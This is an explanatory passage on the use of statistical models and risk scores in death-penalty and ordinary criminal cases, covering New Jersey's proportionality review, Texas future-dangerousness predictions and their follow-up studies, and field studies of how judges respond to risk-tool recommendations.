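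This correction does not help if the recorded facts are biased. For example, if detectives and prosecutors searched harder for aggravating factors when the victim was white, the files would describe those murders as worse, and the model would treat those descriptions as accurate. The correction is also harder to apply to language models, which learn from ordinary text instead of coded cases and can show racial differences of their own.

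### New Jersey's computed probabilities

New Jersey brought back the death penalty in 1982, and its Supreme Court later used a statistical model to check death sentences that juries had imposed. The court asked Baldus to design a system of proportionality review. *Death Penalty Proportionality Review Project* (Baldus, 1991) recommended a system based on the state's own record of murder cases. One part, frequency analysis, measured how often similar cases had ended in a death sentence. In the other, precedent-seeking review, the justices themselves compared the facts of those cases.

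The first person whose sentence went through this system was Robert Marshall, an insurance broker who paid to have his wife killed in 1984. He wanted the insurance money and a life with another woman. The jury found one aggravating factor, the payment, and two mitigating ones, including his clean record. The penalty hearing lasted 25 minutes, and neither side presented new evidence.

Part of the frequency analysis, later called the index-of-outcomes test, was a logistic regression that calculated the probability of a death sentence from the facts of a case. Baldus (1991), in *State v. Robert Marshall*, reported these results from the main models:

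| Cases used to fit the model | Marshall's case included | Marshall's case left out |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that reached a penalty trial | 50% | 19% |
| All cases eligible for the death penalty | 17% | 5% |

The 50% estimate had a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 96%, so the data were consistent with almost any probability. When Baldus added a variable for an insurance motive, Marshall's estimated probability of a death sentence rose to 99%. Marshall was the only defendant in the analysis with that motive, and he had been sentenced to death.

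Marshall's own case mattered so much because only three other defendants in the data had hired a killer, and all three had received life sentences. His death sentence was therefore the model's only evidence that New Jersey juries sentence such defendants to death. Baldus recognized the objection to including Marshall's case but still considered the estimates that included it the most relevant. Six features made Marshall unusually blameworthy, and the formula adequately captured only two of them, so Baldus used the death sentence as a proxy for the other four. This reasoning is circular because it assumes that the jury's judgment was sound in order to test whether it was.

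The weights for hired killers were just as fragile. Juries found that a defendant had killed for payment in only three cases, and imposed death in two. With so few cases, the model for penalty trials estimated that killing for payment multiplied the odds of a death sentence by more than 20,000.

Baldus warned the court not to take the probabilities at face value, and re-ranked the 20 cases closest to Marshall's by hand. In the new ranking, six of the ten penalty-trial cases closest to Marshall's had ended in death sentences. The court upheld Marshall's sentence in 1992, but a federal court later overturned it.

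### The court's retreat

In *State of New Jersey v. David Loftin* (February 1999), the New Jersey Supreme Court acknowledged serious shortcomings in the method. It stopped comparing cases by their number of aggravating and mitigating factors and asked a judge, David Baime, to examine the rest of the method. Six months later, the court abandoned the computed probabilities for individual defendants (*In re: Proportionality Review Project*, 1999).

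The main reason was that the models had too many variables for so few death sentences. By 2000, the database contained only 53. An adviser, the statistician John Tukey, recommended between five and ten variables for models based on so few sentences. A model with many more can overfit, which means it fits each past sentence using some peculiarity of the case, as happened with the insurance variable in Marshall's case, and then predicts new cases badly. Baime also found that some defendants' scores changed substantially as new cases arrived each year, so how culpable a prisoner appeared could depend on when the court ran the program.

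New Jersey's juries had imposed only ten death sentences in five years, and the court noted the irony that their reluctance had left too little data to test reliably for racial bias. More powerful software would not solve this problem, because it would not create more cases.

The court kept regression for testing racial bias because this requires fewer variables than predicting a sentence. The model needs only the important influences on the outcome that are also related to race, rather than all of them. In 2000, the court found no reliable evidence that race had affected death sentences. A simple comparison suggested that prosecutors sought death more often when the victim was white, but the other methods did not confirm it. The court required defendants to "relentlessly document" the risk of racial bias, so several methods had to agree. Justice Virginia Long objected that this standard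 had no basis in law or reason.

### The Papasavvas case

The New Jersey Supreme Court vacated a death sentence as disproportionate only after it had stopped using the computed probabilities. In *State v. Peter Papasavvas* (2002), it overturned Papasavvas's death sentence by four votes to three. In 1996, he had broken into the home of Mildred Place, who was 64, killed her and stolen from her. He had suffered a serious brain injury in a motorcycle accident, and his father had beaten him as a child.

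The court first compared Papasavvas with other people who had killed during a robbery in a home. Excluding his own case, 4 of 49 (8.2%) had been sentenced to death, compared with 11.2% of all defendants eligible for it. The majority thought these figures showed no consensus for or against death, so it relied mainly on reading the cases. Only one of the 19 cases it chose for comparison had ended in a death sentence, and that defendant had a long record of violent crime. The majority judged all but three of the other defendants at least as culpable as Papasavvas.

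Much depended on how the court described the crime. The prosecution said that Papasavvas had ambushed Place, and the defence said that she had surprised him. The verdict did not settle which account was true, so the majority assumed the one that favoured Papasavvas. The three dissenters would have accepted the prosecution's account. A program could not have avoided this dispute, because someone would have had to enter one account or the other.

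The same kind of review could also leave a death sentence in place, as in *State v. Ambrose A. Harris*, where the New Jersey Supreme Court found the sentence of a man who had shown no remorse to be proportionate.

It is hard to say whether the statistics prevented any executions. New Jersey's Supreme Court reversed or vacated nearly every death sentence that came before it, and the state had executed nobody since 1963, according to *New Jersey's Road to Abolition* (2008). Many of those sentences fell because of legal errors such as faulty jury instructions. The state abolished the death penalty in 2007, after a commission concluded that abolition would remove the risk of disproportionate death sentences (Death Penalty Information Center, *Legislative Activity New Jersey*).

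### Recommending death and questioning it

A judge who saw Marshall's 50% before choosing a sentence might take it as moderate support for death. A court reviewing a death sentence can treat the same figure, with its interval from 4% to 96%, as a sign that it needs to read the cases itself. If the model's probability is much too high, a program that recommends sentences could cause a new death sentence, whereas one used only for review would at worst help preserve a death sentence that a jury had already imposed.

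In either use, someone has to decide how high the probability must be. In 1999, Justice Alan Handler wanted the court to uphold a death sentence only if similar defendants generally received death. The majority replied that no case could ever meet that standard in New Jersey, because its juries chose death so rarely. It continued to look only for sentences that were clearly out of line with those in similar cases. Both rules could use the same statistics, but Handler's would have spared nearly everyone, while most death sentences survived this review under the majority's.

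Using a model only to question death sentences should reduce their number, but it can make racial disparities worse. In the example of the divided city, courts imposed 48 death sentences, 34 for killing white victims and 14 for killing black victims. Suppose an appeal court uses the model that omits race and vacates every death sentence with a score below 20%. This removes all 18 death sentences from the south of the city and leaves 30, about 27 for killing white victims and 3 for killing black victims. The ratio rises from about 2.4 to 1 to about 9 to 1.

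## Follow-up studies: predictions of dangerousness compared with later conduct

Unlike New Jersey's models, which predicted court decisions, a risk assessment instrument predicts the defendant's conduct, so researchers can check the prediction against what the defendant later does. They have done this for decades in capital cases, mostly in Texas, where a defendant's eligibility for a death sentence depends partly on a forecast of violence.

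### The Texas question

A Texas jury cannot impose a death sentence unless it finds "a probability" that the defendant would commit violent crimes and so remain a threat to society, an issue lawyers call future dangerousness. Legislators added this requirement in a committee at the end of their 1973 session with almost no debate, according to *Deadly Speculation* (2004), a report by the Texas Defender Service, whose lawyers represent death-row prisoners. The question often decides the case. Texas juries chose life in 126 capital trials between 1974 and 1988, 107 of them because they had not found the defendant dangerous.

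Thomas Barefoot was convicted in 1978 of murdering a Texas police officer. His four earlier convictions were all for non-violent offences. At his sentencing hearing the prosecution called two psychiatrists, John Holbrook and James Grigson, who had never examined him. Each heard a hypothetical question describing Barefoot's record and the murder, then diagnosed him as a sociopath. Grigson put the chance of further violence at "one hundred percent and absolute". The jury took an hour to reach the answers that required a death sentence.

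Holbrook and Grigson made clinical predictions, which are forecasts based on an expert's own judgment of the individual. The American Psychiatric Association told the US Supreme Court that about two in three psychiatric predictions of long-term violence were wrong. In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the majority held that the Constitution allowed the testimony anyway, and Texas executed Barefoot in 1984. The majority reasoned that judges already relied on similar predictions when they granted bail, and that jurors could hear experts from both sides and decide whom to believe.

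Barefoot's own trial gives that reasoning little support. The defence called no expert. When Barefoot's lawyer asked about research on failed predictions, Grigson replied that only a small minority of psychiatrists accepted it and that the American Psychiatric Association did not. The association later said the opposite in its brief, too late for the jury to consider.

Dissenting in *Barefoot v. Estelle*, Justice Harry Blackmun argued that statistics predict violence better than psychiatrists do, and that anyone can apply them. His argument supports actuarial prediction, which uses a fixed rule to compute a forecast from group data, as risk software does. Perlin (2024), in *Their Futures, So Full of Dread*, calls *Barefoot* the most heavily criticised criminal procedure decision of modern times. States can still exclude psychiatric predictions of dangerousness under their own rules of evidence.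 But if the Constitution permits testimony as certain as Grigson's, it probably permits a program's risk score too.

Some experts also treated race as a sign of danger. The Texas Defender Service found that the psychologist Walter Quijano testified in at least seven Texas capital cases that belonging to a racial minority made a defendant more dangerous. Duane Buck's own lawyer called Quijano as a witness, although Quijano's report said that being black increased the probability of violence. In *Buck v. Davis* (2017), the Supreme Court ruled in Buck's favour, and he later received a life sentence. Designers of prison-violence scales now usually leave race out, but income could stand in for it in a program, as neighbourhood did in the example of the divided city. Quijano had also told a jury that poor people were riskier than others.

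### What the prisoners did next

The Texas Defender Service obtained the prison disciplinary records of 155 people whom Texas juries had sentenced to death after a prosecution expert called them dangerous. It counted an assault as serious if the injury needed more than first aid. Eight of the 155 (5%) had committed a serious assault, and none had killed again. Another 31 had no disciplinary violations. The Texas Defender Service concluded that the experts were wrong 95% of the time.

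Serious assaults were also rare among prisoners who left death row, where opportunities for violence may be limited. Of the 155 prisoners, 48 had their sentences reduced and spent an average of about 21 years in prison, much of it outside death row. Two of these 48 (4%) committed a serious assault, compared with three of the 67 whom Texas had executed and three of the 40 still on death row.

The sample was also incomplete, because the researchers found cases through published appeal decisions and lists from prosecutors, some of whom declined to help. Official records miss some violence, although guards are more likely to notice a serious injury than a threat. Texas's highest criminal court has said that jurors should consider whether the defendant would be dangerous "in or out of prison", however long a life sentence would last. Prison records cannot rule out that a prisoner who behaved well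 for 20 years under guard might have been violent if free.

A more basic problem is that the 95% figure doesn't show whether the experts could predict violence better than chance. If only 5% of all murderers commit a serious assault in prison, anyone who predicts violence for a random selection of them will be wrong 95% of the time. To test the experts' skill, a study must check whether the people they called dangerous turned out more violent than the people they called safe.

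In *Probability of Criminal Acts of Violence*, Reidy, Sorensen and Cunningham (2013) made that comparison in Oregon, which copied the Texas question. They followed 115 men for an average of 15 years after their juries answered it. They counted a man as violent if he caused at least a moderate injury, such as a cut needing stitches, or committed three or more assaults of any kind. They also reviewed earlier studies that defined serious assault differently, and two of those studies allow the same comparison.

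| Prisoners | Violent, among those the jury called dangerous | Violent, among those the jury did not |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, 1974–1988 | 5.5% of 90 | 7.5% of 107 |
| Federal prisons | 5.9% of 34 | 5.3% of 38 |
| Oregon, 1985–2010 | about 10% of 78 | about 10% of 37 |

The juries' predictions were no better than guesses. Only one man in the Oregon sample killed again, and his jury had not thought him dangerous. The numbers are too small to rule out a modest difference in conduct. Death-row restrictions could also have hidden a difference in Oregon, where 50 of the 78 men whom juries called dangerous went to death row. Those restrictions can't explain the Texas results, because all 90 men in the first group had left death row for the ordinary prison population.

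The Oregon juries seem to have relied on the wrong signs. They predicted violence for 23 of the 28 defendants aged 40 or over, although prisoners generally become less violent with age. They also predicted it for all nine whose crimes involved maiming or torture. Software trained to reproduce juries' answers would learn these mistakes, so a designer who wants to predict violence needs to train it on prisoners' conduct instead.

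Records of later conduct cannot correct a wrongful conviction. Grigson placed Randall Dale Adams, convicted of killing a Dallas police officer, at the "very extreme" end of the scale. Adams was innocent and spent more than 12 years in prison without a disciplinary violation. As in Walter McMillian's case, a program that relied on the guilty verdict would have repeated the error.

### Scales for prison violence

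Several well-known instruments that predict violence after release do poorly at predicting it in American prisons, according to *Improbable Predictions at Capital Sentencing* (Cunningham and Sorensen, 2010). The alternative to a death sentence is now usually life without parole, and a score based on released offenders may be of little use in predicting the conduct of someone who will never be released.

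Cunningham and Sorensen (2007), in *Capital Offenders in Texas Prisons*, built the first actuarial scale specifically for capital offenders, the Risk Assessment Scale for Prison – Capital. They started from an earlier scale based on 6,390 Texas murderers and adapted it using 136 men serving sentences other than death for capital murders. The scoring is simple enough to do by hand:

- one point for killing during a robbery or burglary
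- one point for having been in prison before
- one point for entering prison at 35 or younger, and another for entering under 21

The scale does not include the number of victims, which did not help to predict violence in this group. A 19-year-old with no record who shoots a shopkeeper in a robbery scores 3, while a 40-year-old former prisoner who tortures and kills three people without robbing anyone scores 1. That may be a sensible ranking of danger in prison, but most people would probably consider the second crime worse.

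The men had been in prison for an average of 2.4 years when the researchers checked their records. None scored 4.

| Score | Men | Any potentially violent offence | Any assault | Assault causing serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 29 | 10.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 55 | 29.1% | 10.9% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 52 | 59.6% | 25.0% | 11.5% |
| All | 136 | 36.8% | 14.0% | 5.1% |

A common measure of accuracy for such scales is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen violent prisoner scores higher than a randomly chosen non-violent one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect scale gives 1. This scale reached 0.766 for serious assaults, far better than the juries, but 46 of the 52 men with the highest score had not seriously injured anyone.

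The scale's true accuracy is probably lower than measured. Cunningham and Sorensen chose which items to keep using the same 136 men on whom they then tested the scale, and only seven of those men had committed a serious assault. They describe the scale as a research instrument. The men had also avoided a death sentence, so they may differ from defendants whom a jury is about to sentence. The 5.1% should not be multiplied to cover a life sentence, because prison violence tends to peak early and then decline.

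A later study, *Using Base Rates and Correlational Data to Supplement Clinical Risk Assessments* (2013), used records of nearly 2,000 imprisoned capital murderers, with age, education, earlier imprisonment and gang membership as inputs. The larger sample helps, but gang membership is hard to use at trial because a court often cannot know whether a defendant will join a prison gang.

### The dispute over the Psychopathy Checklist

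Some experts in capital trials have relied on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised. An examiner uses records and usually an interview to score a person on 20 traits and behaviours, such as lack of remorse. In 2020, DeMatteo, Hart, Heilbrun and other researchers argued in *Statement of Concerned Experts on the Use of the Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised* that the checklist "cannot and should not" be used to predict serious violence in prison, especially when a life is at stake.

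The checklist's defenders, including its creator, Robert Hare, responded with objections and new analyses. DeMatteo (2020) replied to them in *Death Is Different*. A further commentary, *The PCL-R and Capital Sentencing*, described the reasons for a ban as debatable and called for more research in real-life settings. The commentary drew partly on studies that included general violence.

The two sides disagree in part because they have different outcomes in mind. Palo Alto University's *What not to use in assessing risk for institutional violence* explains that jurors at this stage usually choose between death and life in prison, and release is rarely an option. A checklist could help predict fights, or crimes after release, and still be nearly useless for predicting serious injuries in a high-security prison. In capital trials, the critics have the better case, because even if the checklist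 predicts serious violence somewhat better than chance, most of the people it identifies as dangerous will never commit any.

### A worked example: why most people flagged are not violent

Suppose that 5% of prisoners commit serious violence, and that a test catches 70% of them while wrongly flagging 30% of the rest. These are invented figures, though not far from the results for the Texas scale. Out of 1,000 prisoners:

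| | Later violent | Not violent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35 | 285 | 320 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 665 | 680 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 35 of the 320 people flagged, about 11%, are violent. The test is still informative, because a flagged prisoner is five times as likely to be violent as one who is not flagged. But for most flagged prisoners to be violent, the test would have to flag fewer than 4% of nonviolent prisoners while still catching 70% of violent ones, and no test in these studies comes close to that.

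The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of the group who turn out to be violent. If the designers also count threats, fights and possession of a weapon as violence, as some researchers do, the base rate in the Texas sample rises to about 37%. The same test would then be correct for about 58% of the people it flagged. A vendor could truthfully advertise that most people its software flags go on to commit "violent or potentially violent" acts, and a judge might not realise that many of those acts were fistfights.

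### Which way would accurate scores push?

Group statistics favour the defence in capital trials. In the 2010 paper, Cunningham and Sorensen report that testimony based on them, when it is offered, invariably comes from the defence, while clinical testimony based on the defendant's crime and personality comes from the prosecution. They followed 73 defendants for whom Cunningham had prepared an assessment or testified that serious violence in prison was unlikely. Over an average of 4.4 years, one attempted a serious assault and none completed one.

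These results are weaker evidence of predictive skill than they look. Cunningham checked his own predictions, although research assistants coded the files independently. Only six of 23 state prison systems supplied records. More importantly, someone who predicted "unlikely" for every capital defendant would nearly always be right. The prediction is useful to a jury because it is true of almost all of them, and jurors may not expect that.

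A program could accurately describe the top group on the Texas scale as "high risk" or as "88% did not seriously injure anyone in the first two years", but the first description sounds like a reason for a death sentence. Cunningham and Sorensen numbered their risk levels instead of calling them low, medium and high, because serious violence was uncommon at every level.

The law does not specify how high a score must be. If "probability" meant more likely than not, and violence meant serious injury in prison, no group in these studies would qualify, and an accurate program would advise against death in nearly every Texas case. If jurors think an 11% chance is enough, that score could support a death sentence. Reidy and colleagues cite interviews in which expecting violence moved jurors strongly towards death, while not expecting it moved them little towards life. In the formula for switching,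 a larger share would therefore follow advice towards death than advice towards life.

The effect on death sentences also depends largely on what the score replaces. If it replaces a witness like Grigson, the jury hears a risk of 11% instead of 100%, and death sentences should fall. If the court previously heard no expert on dangerousness, a "high risk" label could add death sentences. Young defendants may be particularly vulnerable, because courts often treat youth as a reason for mercy, but the scale adds as many as two points for it.

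Cunningham and Sorensen think their scale may be most useful for identifying prisoners who are especially unlikely to commit an assault. Reporting only those results would be one-way advice, though jurors might still draw conclusions from a missing result.

### What AI would and would not change

AI can combine far more facts than a three-item scale. In *On the Ethics and Practicalities of Artificial Intelligence, Risk Assessment, and Race*, Hogan, Davidge and Corabian (2021) describe AI as an enhanced form of actuarial prediction, with the same strengths and weaknesses. They accept that tested instruments consistently outperform unaided clinical judgment, but doubt that methods that work for analyzing medical images will work as well for predicting violence.

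A prediction of violence can change what happens next, which makes it hard to check afterwards. A program that reads chest X-rays can improve by being told which of its answers were right, because those answers do not alter the patient's lungs. Hogan and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that flags a man called John, whom police then detain. If John hurts nobody, the algorithm may have been wrong, or the police may have prevented an attack. Recording the case as an error could teach the program to ignore real warning signs, but recording it as a success assumes that John would have been violent.

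Capital cases make this problem worse because death row isolates prisoners and execution ends their records. Suppose a program flags 100 defendants as dangerous, all of them go to death row, and five would have seriously injured someone in an ordinary prison. Isolation may prevent all five assaults. If the designers retrain the program on those records, it will learn that the flagged traits are harmless, but if they leave the records out, it will learn only from defendants whom juries spared.

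The outcome data can also be biased. Hogan and colleagues cite a review of many studies, which found that police were more likely to arrest members of minority groups even after allowing for the seriousness of the offence and the strength of the evidence. Prison records could have a similar flaw, since a guard often decides whether to record a scuffle as an assault. Training only on serious injuries would reduce this problem but would leave too few cases, as in New Jersey and for the Texas scale, which had seven.

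Court decisions sometimes provide the missing outcomes unintentionally. Hogan and colleagues describe a group of patients whom professionals had judged too dangerous to leave secure institutions. A Supreme Court decision led to their transfer anyway, and few of them went on to commit violence. The closest equivalent among people sentenced to death is the group of 48 Texas prisoners whose sentences were reduced. Their later conduct is on record because they left death row, in at least some cases after a legal error unrelated to how dangerous they were.

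## Field studies: judges given risk scores in ordinary criminal cases

Prisoners' later conduct can show whether a prediction was right, but not how a judge would have used it. The best evidence on how judges use predictions comes from American courts that give them risk scores in ordinary cases, mostly at bail hearings and when sentencing drug and property offenders. Stevenson and Doleac report in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019) that courts in 28 states used such scores at sentencing by 2019. None of the defendants in the studies below faced a death sentence.

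### How accurate the scores are

Most of these tools are simple checklists, although news reports often call them AI. Virginia's tool for drug, theft and fraud cases adds 13 points if the defendant is under 30, and 9 points if the defendant has been incarcerated five or more times before. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which bail courts in more than 40 counties use, adds up points for nine factors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one tool in real use that relied on more advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

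The usual measure of accuracy is again the AUC. If each person who reoffended is paired with each person who did not, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the one who reoffended scored higher. A tool with an AUC of 0.75 therefore ranks the wrong person higher in a quarter of pairs. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six bail tools with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73, including the PSA and COMPAS, the commercial tool at issue in the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*. For sentencing tools, the range was 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people.

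The AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. Doubling everyone's predicted risk would not change the AUC, because the order would stay the same. A calibration test can detect that kind of error by checking whether about 10% of the people with a predicted risk of 10% go on to reoffend. Very few studies report calibration, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. In Texas, where jurors must decide whether future violence is probable, a badly calibrated score could mislead them even if it ranked defendants well.

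More sophisticated software may not help much if it uses the same facts. Stevenson and Doleac built a machine-learning model for Virginia, and it predicted new convictions about as well as the state's checklist. Neither explained more than 3% of the variation in who reoffended, though the tenth of defendants rated riskiest had a reconviction rate about 14 percentage points higher than the tenth rated safest. A language model that reads the whole case file might do better or worse, but none of the tools in these studies did that.

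### Virginia: one-way advice with two-way effects

Courts have often adopted risk scores in the hope of sending fewer people to prison, as Stevenson and Doleac (2018) note in a brief on Kentucky and Virginia. Virginia's legislature wanted to keep a quarter of non-violent offenders out of jail or prison to make room for violent ones. From July 2002, the cover sheet that judges received before sentencing had a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which a prosecutor or probation officer ticked if the defendant's score was low. The alternative was usually probation, or a short jail term for someone who would otherwise have gone to prison. If the score was higher, the box was left empty and the state's ordinary sentencing guidelines applied as before.

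This advice could only be for leniency, and judges followed it in 44% of the cases where the box was ticked. To test whether the tick itself made a difference, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants who scored just low enough to get it with otherwise very similar defendants who narrowly missed it. Those who missed it were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer.

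Even so, the tool did not reduce imprisonment overall. Stevenson and Doleac examined 77,065 felony cases from the years around the reform, comparing the change among eligible defendants with the change among those who could not receive a score. The tool's net effect on the chance of imprisonment was less than half a percentage point. Judges apparently became more lenient when the box was ticked and harsher when it was left empty.

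The table shows how this could happen for 1,000 defendants. The last column uses the rates Stevenson and Doleac found, but the rates without the tool are invented.

| | Defendants | Diverted without the tool | Diverted with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box ticked | 340 | 102 | 150 |
| Box empty | 660 | 152 | 106 |
| All | 1,000 | 254 | 256 |

The same pattern may explain why another study of the Virginia tool looks much more favourable. Researchers at Tulane University examined more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions. A recommendation raised low-risk offenders' chance of avoiding jail by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny, according to the university's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*. Those figures cover only people who received the recommendation, like the 340 in the first row, so they do not show what happened to everyone else.

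The Tulane researchers also found that about 14% of offenders reoffended when the judge followed the recommendation, compared with nearly 26% when the judge jailed them against it. The lead researcher, Yi-Jen Ho, concludes that following the advice reduces reoffending. But judges may have jailed the people who seemed most dangerous for reasons the checklist did not cover, and those people might have reoffended more often whatever the judge did. Stevenson and Doleac, who compared all eligible defendants before and after the reform, found no robust evidence that the tool reduced reoffending.

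Under Virginia's risk tool for sex offenders, a high score raised the top of the recommended sentencing range by 50%, 100% or 300%, and a low score left it unchanged. Yet after the state introduced the tool in 2001, sentences for rape fell by about 24% on average, though the data are consistent with a fall of anywhere from about 4% to more than a third. Judges punished high scorers more severely, but they reduced sentences for low scorers by more.

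Judges do draw conclusions from the absence of a recommendation, which is the main theoretical weakness of one-way advice. This can also help defendants, because a program that flagged only the most dangerous murderers could lead judges to spare some of the others.

The main weakness of the Virginia research is that it cannot separate the score's effect on judges from its effect on prosecutors. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions came from guilty pleas, often with a sentence already agreed, and the score was available during the negotiations. Also, about 30% of the defendants who seemed eligible had no score on record. Some were probably ineligible, but in other cases court staff seem to have skipped the form.

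### Kentucky: adding a recommendation to a score

In most courts, judges start receiving scores and recommendations at the same time, so researchers cannot tell which one changed the judges' decisions. Kentucky introduced them separately. Before June 2011, its bail judges could see whether a tool rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. The state then began to recommend that judges not require money bail from anyone with a low or moderate rating, without changing how the tool calculated risk.

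Albright found that decisions without money bail rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants, compared with the trend for high-risk ones. The reform also required judges to consider the risk rating, which they seem to have done in about 80% of cases before the reform. Allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. The recommendation gave judges no new information about the defendant, so it should have made no difference if they used the tool only for information.

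Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced minor charges and had no risk factors. Judges hardly need software to see that such people are low-risk, so the increase supports Albright's view that the recommendation worked by shifting some of the blame away from judges if a defendant later offended. Judges may instead have read the recommendation as a statement of what the state wanted them to do. The study can't easily distinguish these explanations because it records judges' decisions but not their reasons.

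Withdrawing lenient advice may have a large effect too. Albright cites research on American immigration detention, where the release rate fell by half after the software stopped recommending release. The agency changed the software's risk predictions at the same time, so the end of those recommendations may explain only part of the drop.

### Dane County: a randomised trial

The studies in Virginia and Kentucky compare groups that may differ in unrecorded ways. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided this problem by randomly assigning whether the judge saw the PSA. The judge received the score only in even-numbered cases. Kosuke Imai and co-authors analysed the results from 1,891 cases.

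The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 70% of the cases where the score was available. But showing the score did not significantly change how often the judge released people who went on to offend, or restricted people who would not have offended. The 70% match, like the acceptance rates from Shanghai, is therefore weak evidence of how much the software influenced decisions.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the trial reasonably powered, but it could still have missed a small effect. Each main outcome occurred for about 30% of defendants. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would usually detect a change of 6 percentage points and miss a change of 2. There were also weak signs in the data of opposite effects on men and women, which could have cancelled out in the average.

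A more serious weakness is that only one judge took part, as Raji and Liu point out. That judge may have been unusually sceptical of software, or unusually good at predicting risk without it. Seeing the score in half the cases could also have changed the judge's approach to the other half. For example, a judge who noticed that the PSA weighted missed court dates heavily might start to do the same in every case. The two groups would then look alike even though the software had changed the judge's decisions in both. The trial could also have understated the score's influence, as pilot studies can, because the judge did not see the score in every case.

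### When departures help and when they do harm

Judges in these studies departed from the recommendation often, but how often varied a great deal.

| Court | Recommendation | Share of cases in which judges departed |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Avoid jail or prison | 56% |
| Dane County | Bail conditions | 30% |
| Large mid-Atlantic city | Release before trial | 12% |
| Large mid-Atlantic city | Detain before trial | 54% |

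The figures for the mid-Atlantic city come from Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. Judges there released 83% of all defendants, so they would probably have released most of those recommended for release even without the advice. The figures therefore may not show that judges are much more willing to follow lenient advice than harsh advice.

Angelova and colleagues used the city's data to test whether departures improved decisions. The data covered 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges. By law, those judges could consider only whether the defendant would miss court or commit a new crime, so the researchers could count mistakes. They compared each judge's decisions with releasing the same share of defendants but choosing those with the lowest scores.

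Nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The researchers used the records of judges who released nearly everyone to estimate how the defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved. The results depend on that estimate, though they changed little when the researchers calculated it in other ways.

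About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. The share of people they released who missed court or were arrested again was, on average, 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. About 69% of the judges did worse than if they had chosen at random. About 10% beat the algorithm, so banning all departures from its recommendations would have made their decisions worse.

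The better judges departed from the risk scores about as often as the weaker judges and had no more experience. They were less likely to be former police officers. In a survey, they put more weight than the weaker judges on mental health, drug problems and money, and less on demographic facts such as race. The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After a defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became more likely to detain other people whose own risk was low.

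In the Dane County trial, by contrast, the PSA used alone would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did, according to an analysis described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. Whether departures help therefore depends on both the judge and the tool. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), by Lee, Alvero and colleagues, cites research in which child welfare staff screening calls about possible abuse were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to reject it. This is mildly encouraging for courts with deviation alerts, although a Chinese court president may be harder to persuade than a social worker's supervisor.

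Sentencing judges may consider how much blame a person deserves as well as the risk of reoffending, so a departure from the tool's advice is not always a mistake. Virginia's judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to spare defendants under 23 from jail or prison than older ones with the same score and recommended sentence. Young people reoffend more, so this leniency made the tool less effective at preventing crime. But as Stevenson told WHYY in *Can algorithms help judges make fair decisions?*, a court that cared only about risk could lock up all teenage boys until they were about 30.

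Judges' leniency towards young defendants only partly offset the tool's effect on them. After Virginia introduced the tool, the chance of imprisonment for defendants under 23 rose by about 4 percentage points relative to older ones. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that it would have risen by about 15 points if judges had always followed the tool. A judge in a capital case might likewise partly discount a high danger score for a 19-year-old and still be more likely to impose death than without the score.

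In both studies, judges' departures from the tool's advice favoured white defendants, but the studies differ on where the gap arose. One study found that when Virginia's tool did not recommend leniency, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to grant it anyway to black defendants than to white defendants with the same score. The Tulane researchers instead found the gap among people whom the tool did recommend for leniency. Judges rejected that advice more often when the offender was black, and black offenders served about a month longer than similar white offenders.

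Stevenson and Doleac found no clear change in racial gaps across Virginia. But in the half of courts that responded most to the tool, sentences for black defendants rose by about 17% relative to those for white defendants, partly because black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges departed more readily for white defendants.

A racial gap can also grow even when every judge treats black and white defendants alike. Kentucky's racial gap grew after its reform, and Stevenson and Doleac attribute much of the increase to regional differences in how much judges used the tool. Suppose judges in one county follow lenient advice 60% of the time, and 900 of the 1,000 low-risk defendants there are white. In another county, judges follow it 20% of the time, and half of the 1,000 low-risk defendants are white. Across both counties, 46% of white defendants benefit but only 27% of black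 defendants do. Capital cases are concentrated in a few counties, so advice to spare defendants could easily have the same uneven effect. Regional differences may not explain all of Kentucky's increase, because Lee and colleagues summarise an earlier paper in which Albright found that judges there more often replaced the lenient recommendation with harsher terms when the defendant was black.

### How modest are the effects?

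Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who found at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, argue that the evidence should ease fears of automation bias. The Dane County trial supports their view, as does the fading of the effect in Virginia. The gap there between defendants just above and just below the cut-off was largest in the tool's first two years and afterwards became hard to distinguish from zero. The share of low-risk defendants whom judges diverted gradually fell from 45–50% to 35–40%. Judges may have decided that the scores were uninformative (one, explaining a lack of interest in them, said "I also don't go to psychics"), or they may have lost interest once the training sessions were over.

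But "modest" may understate the effect. The review does not discuss Albright's study of Kentucky, where recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for some defendants. It does cite a summary of 22 earlier studies in which risk tools cut the odds of imprisonment by 37%. If half of defendants would otherwise have gone to prison, that would reduce the share to about 39%, which is a large change. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so the true effect could be much smaller, but this uncertainty does not show that the effect is small.

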